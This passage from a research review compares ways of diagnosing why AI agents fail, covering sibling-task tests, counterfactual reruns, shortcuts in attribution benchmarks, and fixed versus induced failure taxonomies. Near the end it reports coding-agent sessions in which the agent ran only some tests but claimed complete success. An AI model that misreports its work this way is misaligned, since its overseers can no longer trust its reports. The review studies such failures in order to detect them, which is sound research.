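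Huang and colleagues applied the system to 22 combinations of model and harness, starting from 14 tasks in 10 benchmarks. They collected 1,244 explained failures and grouped them into 536 described failure modes. But only a small part of this collection went through the sibling test. In the experiment they report, the system proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 before its search budget ran out:

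| Result on sibling tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | 20 |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| It recurred in none | 48 |
| The agent attempted fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings for a verdict, about half predicted no further failure and about a fifth met the criterion for a recurring behaviour.

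In the paper's human validation, two annotators read 30 failures, each with the description that ProbeAgent had assigned and a similar description from another group. They accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the alternatives. This is good evidence that the descriptions are specific and match what happened in the runs, but it doesn't show that the proposed causes are correct. For example, "Stopped without saving the file" can be an accurate description even if the proposed trigger didn't cause the failure.

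A failed prediction doesn't prove an explanation false. The agent may have made a real but unusual mistake, or the sibling may have lacked a condition that mattered. Huang and colleagues call such failures task-specific, which is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean the explanation was wrong.

Successful predictions can also be misleading. The agent normally attempts each sibling three times, and a sibling counts if the error recurs in at least one attempt. If an agent makes an error in 30% of its attempts, independently each time, it will make the error at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The chance that at least two of three siblings count is then about 73%, so an error the agent usually avoids would often qualify as a recurring behaviour.

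Recurrence also doesn't show that the trigger causes the error, because the agent might make the same error without it. A stronger test would add matching tasks that lack only the trigger.

For the date-parsing run, the explanation to test is that the agent edits a function without checking that the application uses it when a search returns more matches than the harness shows. One sibling could ask the agent to fix the rounding of prices in a shop's software. Another could involve a program that reads configuration files, and a third could involve sorting names in an address book. Each project would contain a live function and an unused copy, with enough matches to push the live one past the limit of 50. Each would also have a control version with only 30 matches, all of them visible. The results could point in several directions:

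| Where the agent edits the unused copy | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Only in the long searches | The shortened output contributes to the error |
| In both versions | The agent tends to accept the first plausible match, even when it can see the live function |
| In neither version | The original error was unusual, or the siblings left out something important |

The second result would also correct the original explanation. A better notice from the harness would not help much if the agent makes the same choice with complete search results.

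### Changing the suspected cause

A more direct test is to correct the blamed step and let the agent continue, as Wang and colleagues did for 30 failed runs. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this test for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. DoVer divides a failed run into attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model proposes which step went wrong and why, and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores the state before that step and runs the agents from there three times.

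Another model judges whether the agents carried out the change and how many milestones on the way to a solution they reached. The verdict depends on both. The last column adds up the results from three sets of tasks based on web research and general questions:

| Verdict | What happened in the three reruns | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | At least two succeeded | 49 |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeeded, but at least two carried out the change and made more than 20% extra progress | 16 |
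| Refuted | Fewer than two succeeded, and at least two carried out the change without that much progress | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else | 123 |

More than half of the 234 interventions were inconclusive, most often because the agents did not follow the new instructions. In one case, an agent had to find a paper linked at the bottom of a web article. DoVer's instruction was to jump to the end of the page, but the agent had no tool for that. It scrolled down one screen and never reached the link.

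This rerun's failure doesn't count against the explanation, because the suspected cause was still there. An experiment has to change a condition to test whether it caused a failure, and this one changed only the instruction. Ma and colleagues later gave the agent a tool for scrolling to the bottom and repaired its handling of PDF files. DoVer's interventions could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive, including this one.

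In another run, DoVer refuted the model's explanation that an agent had failed because it could not find a data file. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, which it did, and the run still failed. The agent had already opened that file in the original run. But a "refuted" verdict needs care when a run contains two faults, because repairing one may leave the run failing even though both explanations are correct.

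An explanation can also be "validated" by chance. An agent that would succeed in 30% of unchanged reruns has about a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two of three reruns after a useless edit. This matters most for DoVer's fourth set of tasks, which are mathematics problems. The system had solved 91% of these at the first attempt, and 49% of the reruns of its failures succeeded after an edit. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, but without a comparison group of unchanged reruns, we cannot tell how many.

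*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) added that control. Its benchmark uses the simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from a repeat of its own action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the repeat, so four successes against one gives 80% − 20% = 60 points. The benchmark also removes free-text comments from the replacement action so that the model can't send the agent a plan. On 62 failures, the highest-scoring of 13 models, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points over the control, though its lead over the other models was not statistically significant.

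This is strong evidence that models can find changes that repair a run. However, Canale and Soulis point out that such a change need not address the earliest cause.

Any such experiment also depends on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using a fixed script in place of a language model and tools that sometimes failed at random. They saved 24 states and continued from exact copies. When tools failed 5% of the time, nine of the 24 continuations differed from the live run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. Restoring that position removed every difference.

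The copies all matched and the final grade was the same each time, so comparing copies or grades would not have exposed the fault. Researchers therefore have to compare an unedited restored run with the live run, step by step, before they attribute a difference to their edit.

For the date-parsing run, the natural place to intervene is just after the search at step 2. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a suitable method, which keeps everything before a decision fixed and changes only what the model sees at that point. Researchers could continue the run 20 times with the original 50 matches and 20 times with all 64. If the hidden tests passed in 4 of the first group and 16 of the second, restoring the missing matches would have raised the pass rate by 60 percentage points, which would be good evidence that the shortened output caused the failure. If the tests passed in 4 runs in each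 group, the agent probably would have made the same mistake with the complete list.

Suppose the researchers instead tell the agent to search more narrowly, but it repeats the same search, gets the same 50 matches and edits the deprecated copy again. This result is inconclusive, because the agent still hasn't seen the live function. Or suppose the agent sees all 64 matches and edits the live function, but introduces a new bug. The hidden tests fail even though the agent chose the right file, as the explanation implied it would. The researchers should therefore record which file the agent edits as well as whether the tests pass.

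### Labels that need no diagnosis

Fixed labels can be checked against an answer key, which can make them look safer than free-form explanations. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao tested how much of the key simple methods can match without diagnosing the run. They used three benchmarks for identifying the step or agent at fault.

The Who&When Pro benchmark consists of agent runs with inserted errors. Xu and Gao trained a basic text classifier that scores each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. In the only two of the benchmark's agent systems that record the agent's reasoning, the classifier found 95% and 100% of the faulty steps. In the system where it found 100%, GPT-4.1 read the whole run and found 58.8%. A claim such as "the book is ready to be placed" is wrong only if the agent hasn't found the book, so a reader has to check it against earlier steps, but the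 classifier could pick out the step from its wording alone.

The same system has an even simpler clue, because the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error in 310 of its 311 runs. Picking the last step with any reasoning is therefore almost always right. Judges that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added harmless reasoning to the later steps, without moving the error, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points. A high score on data with such a shortcut therefore doesn't show whether the judge used it.

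The tie mentioned earlier, between GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time, came from AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural failures. Separating the two kinds of failure shows why:

| Faulty turn correctly identified | Inserted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The tie depends on the mixture, which is about two thirds inserted errors. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since all the coding failures were inserted, but the result is another reason not to rely on inserted errors alone.

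A score that gives partial credit can also hide a failure to diagnose. In Aegis, the task is to name the set of agents at fault in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on micro-F1, a partial-credit measure, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

Natural failures labelled by people don't contain the traces that inserted errors leave, but the labels can still be wrong. Before building DoVer, Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 labelled runs from the original Who&When benchmark and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones.

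The sibling and rerun tests also work on fixed labels. If a judge labels the date-parsing run "incorrect verification", researchers can make the agent run the project's own tests at step 5 and see whether it then finds and repairs the live function. If it does, that would show that better verification can prevent this failure. The free-form explanation contains more claims, about the search, the choice of file and the check, and each needs its own test.

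## Fixed, induced and no categories compared in use

Researchers can also judge a diagnosis by how many tasks an agent solves after receiving advice based on it. They can compare advice drawn from a fixed list of failure categories, an induced taxonomy (a list derived from that agent's own traces) and free text, using the same agent each time.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, using a system called AdaMAST and taking MAST as the fixed list. Some of them also worked on MAST. A listing for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same title, three uses and main results, but calls the system ATLAS. Both names refer to the same work, so its results count only once.

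### Building a list for one system

AdaMAST reads a sample of traces, identifies the agents' roles, and proposes failure codes. It groups the codes by whether a repair would go in the harness, one agent's role, or the agent's knowledge of the subject. It then removes duplicates and codes without evidence in the traces. The 203 lists that the researchers examined had a median length of 20 codes.

Four language models then label five new traces with the draft list. If their average agreement (kappa) on the broad type of failure is below 0.75, AdaMAST edits the list and repeats the test, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues treat passing the test as evidence of consistency only.

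The check for correctness used human labels on 117 TRAIL traces. On three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system faults), a panel of four models reached a kappa of 0.68 with an induced list and 0.52 with TRAIL's own categories. But on TRAIL's 20 individual categories, the induced list reached about 0.34.

### Choosing among five attempts

The best-known result comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0. For each task, a judge had to pick one of five recorded attempts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, without seeing the test results.

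AdaMAST turns each code into a question for the judge, GPT-5.4, or into a simple automatic check, such as counting retries. A program then keeps the questions and checks that best separate successes from failures on other tasks. The table gives the share of tasks on which the chosen attempt had succeeded, under three harnesses:

| Method | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
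| Judge without failure categories | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Judge with AdaMAST | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Perfect choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

The 89.9% on ForgeCode is the highest score possible, because all five attempts failed on every remaining task. It is 8.1 points above a single attempt and one task above MAST. The workshop abstract lists 89.9% alongside a 15-point gain, but that gain comes from the Claude Code column.

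AdaMAST beat the judge without categories by 1.8, 11.2 and 3.4 points. Its lead over MAST was four tasks on Terminus-2 and three on Claude Code.

Further tests suggest that this lead did not come from matching the list to the system. The judge scored 74.2%, 72.4% and 88.8% with a list induced from mathematics-olympiad problems, and 73.0%, 72.4% and 87.6% with the matching list. The 87.6% is below 89.9% because it was measured without a tie-breaking step based on MAST. Without that step, AdaMAST did slightly worse than MAST on ForgeCode.

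On Terminus-2, the first five codes did as well as all 44. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the automatic checks and the selection program contribute much of the gain. This experiment is therefore good evidence that signs of failure help a judge choose, but weak evidence for induced categories.

### Rewriting an agent system

Another experiment used AdaEvolve, a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and builds on the better versions. Before each rewrite, a language model received either free-text reflection on earlier failures or AdaMAST's failure codes with quotations from the traces.

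| Benchmark | Problems in the final test | Free text | AdaMAST | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming) | 132 | 26.0% | 32.7% | 6.7 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 655 | 87.9% | 91.9% | 4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 35.0% | 42.5% | 7.5 |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 30 | 60.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 |
| DROP (reasoning about text) | 30 | 88.2% | 91.7% | 3.5 |

AdaMAST did better than the free-text approach on all five benchmarks. OlympiadBench has the largest test set and is the only benchmark with a MAST result, 89.5%. There, AdaMAST's system solved 26 more problems than the free-text system and 16 more than the MAST system. However, each result comes from a single search. The free-text search ended after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's ran for 97, which could explain some of the difference.

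The results on the smaller benchmarks are somewhat reassuring. AdaMAST was ahead in all four repeats on TheoremQA, and on DROP it was ahead in four of five and tied in the other.

A separate test on TheoremQA compared ways of presenting the failure evidence. Over three runs, codes and raw excerpts from the traces each averaged 56.7%, and a prose summary of the same judge's output averaged 61.1%. These differences are within the normal variation between runs. Cemri and colleagues accept that the codes' format doesn't explain the gains, and argue that the benefit comes from building a list once and reusing it. This is a reasonable argument that a list is convenient, but it implies that good prose may help a single rewrite just as much.

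### Checking an agent during a run

In the third use, an agent stops at set points, compares its recent work with a list of failures, and repairs any it finds. The researchers tested this on 50 software bugs:

| Help during the run | Claude Code, average of three runs | SWE-agent, one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 50% |
| Free-text reflection | Not tested | 60% |
| MAST | 67.3% | 68% |
| AdaMAST | 70.7% | 70% |

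The two columns come from different models, so their numbers can't be compared. SWE-agent solved five more tasks with free-text reflection than with no help, another four with MAST, and one more with AdaMAST. Most of AdaMAST's advantage over free text therefore came from having any list of failure categories. Claude Code succeeded in 106 of 150 attempts with AdaMAST and 101 with MAST.

A test on 133 questions about documents better isolates the effect of the list of codes, because both agents had to stop and check their work but only one had the list. The agent with the list answered 69 questions correctly, and the other answered 59. If the list made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 10% of the time.

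Naming a failure did not always prevent it. With SWE-agent, the number of runs whose main fault was unrelated changes in the patch fell from 13 without help to none with AdaMAST, but the number whose main fault was makeshift testing rose from 12 to 14. An agent like the one in the date-parsing run might read a warning about weak tests and still test the wrong file.

### Categories that select a repair

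Categories may be more useful when each one leads to a different action. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) repairs wrong answers from systems that search documents, and it chooses the repair based on the type of error. When one general repair was used for every error instead, the improvement in exact-match accuracy was 7 to 11 points smaller. The general repair sometimes searched again when the answer only needed reformatting.

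The benefit was smaller in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026), which groups a model's errors and then writes advice for its prompt. Skipping the categories and writing the advice directly from ten failed runs lowered the score on FOLIO, a logic benchmark, by about two points. Shortening the advice lowered scores by about two points on average across FOLIO and a mathematics benchmark. The detail in the advice seems to have mattered about as much as the categories.

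### Giving the judge checked evidence

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' system, gives its judge a log of the constraints that a run violated, which adds structure to the evidence. It bases these constraints on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run so far. Code checks exact conditions, and a language model checks the rest.

In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's output, and the log recorded that the two numbers didn't match.

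Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced gains over ordinary prompting of 23.6 percentage points in locating the failure and 22.9 in naming its cause, on 115 runs. A later version of the paper has 170 runs and shows smaller gains. Weighting its four groups of runs by size gives these averages:

| What the judge receives | Correct step | Correct category |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory and list of categories | 48.8% | 43.1% |
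| The same, plus a checklist | 50.6% | 45.7% |
| The same, plus the violation log | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| The same, plus both | 54.3% | 52.2% |

The checklist contains yes-or-no questions that help the judge tell the categories apart. It added about two points for the step and three for the category, while the log added about six points for the step and seven for the category. The later paper's abstract reports a 75% improvement in locating failures, but this is a relative gain over the method from the Who&When study, not over the judge in the first row.

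Every judge in the experiment was given the nine categories, so the results don't show whether a judge does better without them. The results mainly support checking the evidence before the judge decides. A free-form judge could probably use the same log, though Barke and colleagues did not try this.

Even with the log, the judge with the checklist never identified some categories correctly. In the 39 customer-service runs, the most common cause of failure was that the user had not given enough information. It accounted for 13 runs, and the judge missed it in all of them, with or without the log.

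The log can also mislead the judge. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that file. The log highlighted a safety block near the end, and the judge identified that block as the cause of the failure instead of the agent's false belief. How AgentRx writes its constraints also matters. When it wrote them all at once from the complete trajectory, adding the log lowered step accuracy on one group of runs from 51.9% to 47.4%. This cheaper version still cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

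### Labelling in stages

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) also found that models need help with detailed categories. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, they studied agents that debate a question over several rounds and built a taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. Their method first reduces each debate to a card with a summary, short tags and supporting evidence, then assigns the tags to categories.

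On 200 debates that people had also labelled, this method reached a micro-F1 of 0.91 for six broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. When models instead labelled whole debates directly, results varied widely and were especially poor for detailed categories. The models had trouble deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

This supports dividing the work into stages, but the direct method lacked several things at once, including the cards and the controlled mapping, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Reducing a debate to a card is also risky, because later steps can't recover anything the summary left out.

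### What fixed categories make possible

A fixed list lets a team compare how common a failure is across models, designs or months. Sebin and colleagues used MAST to compare three models. Pitre and colleagues used their list to compare failed debates with successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both, so they don't explain why some debates failed and others succeeded. Agents persisted with a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Pitre's team used different instructions to label the two groups, so they rely only on large gaps like this one.

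Induced lists make such comparisons harder. Cemri and colleagues compared lists from six subject areas by dividing the number of codes that two lists shared by the total number of distinct codes across the two. The average overlap was only 0.14, but it was 0.50 for broad families of failure.

The order in which a model reads failed runs may change the list of failure categories it produces. In *CUADebug* (2026), a model read failed runs of computer-use agents one at a time and revised a list of categories as it went. The researchers tried four orders, and no two of the resulting lists shared a category name. However, three of the orders covered only about 50 of the 144 runs, and categories with different names may have had similar meanings. The researchers still kept a taxonomy written by people for their main evaluation.

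Fixed labels are also cheap to apply repeatedly. Pitre and colleagues estimate that building their taxonomy and labelling all 3,211 debates cost $13 to $24, or less than one cent per debate. Low cost makes it practical to label enough runs to detect regressions, where a new release makes an old problem more common. Suppose a failure rises from 10% of runs to 15%. With 200 runs from each release, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be chance, but with 1,000 from each it is about 3.4.

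Fixed labels are also easier to audit, because an auditor can check the cited evidence against a written definition instead of testing each claim in a report.

### What free text preserves

The categories in a fixed list can be so broad that counting the failures in each is of little use for repairs. Huang and colleagues sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories and left only five unassigned. But one category, "incomplete", held 264 failures that their method had spread over 163 groups. The median group from their method contained a single failure, and a group that small may describe a precise repair but can't show a trend.

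Some failures also fall outside a fixed list. When Pitre and colleagues asked annotators to describe errors without seeing the taxonomy, 6.6% of those errors fitted none of its detailed categories. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, and 7.6% received a category that MAST doesn't have, such as a failed connection to an outside service.

For the date-parsing run, an induced list can describe the cause more closely than MAST can. AdaMAST's list for Claude Code includes one code for search patterns that miss relevant files and another for fixes in the wrong component. Together, these codes would point a developer to the search and the edit.

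But neither code mentions the harness. A developer relying on them might tell the agent to write better searches and overlook the harness's limit of 50 matches, which a free-form report can describe.

### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Suitable diagnosis | Reason | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging one system | Free-form reports from an agentic judge, then an induced list of recurring problems | The repair may lie in the agent, the harness or the task | Change the suspected cause and rerun the agent |
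| Comparing models | A fixed list, applied to the same tasks by the same judge | The counts must mean the same thing for every model | Measure the judge's errors separately for each model |
| Monitoring releases | A frozen list for every run, with free-form reports on a sample | The list shows trends, and the reports can reveal new failures | When the list or judge changes, relabel some old runs |
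| Cleaning training data | A short verdict on the task and the run, based on an investigation | A program needs a decision to keep or remove each run | Have people check samples of both |

Category labels cost less than a free-form judge, so in monitoring they can cover every run while the judge investigates a sample. When the count in one category rises suddenly, the team can choose runs from that category for the sample. The sample should also include runs without any label, because a new kind of failure may not raise any existing count.

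A team selecting training data first has to decide whether the task was sound, which AutoTriage was built to determine. It also has to decide whether a successful run is worth learning from. Rejecting every run with a failure label can remove too much. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of successful debates, so this filter would discard about nine in ten of them.

Models can make a similar mistake when they work through a checklist. Cemri and colleagues asked two models to predict whether mathematics runs had succeeded. The models' accuracy, averaged over successful and failed runs, fell by 13 to 24 points when they had to check every code first. They found real faults in successful runs and concluded that those runs had failed.

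A team could instead filter on the categories most closely linked to failure. In 150 Claude Code sessions, Cemri and colleagues' judge found 12 whose patches made needlessly broad changes, and 11 of those failed. It also found 61 sessions in which the agent ran only some of the tests but reported complete success. Of these, 41% failed, not much more than the 34% failure rate across all sessions. A team may still want to remove the successful ones, because a model trained on them could learn to overstate its results.
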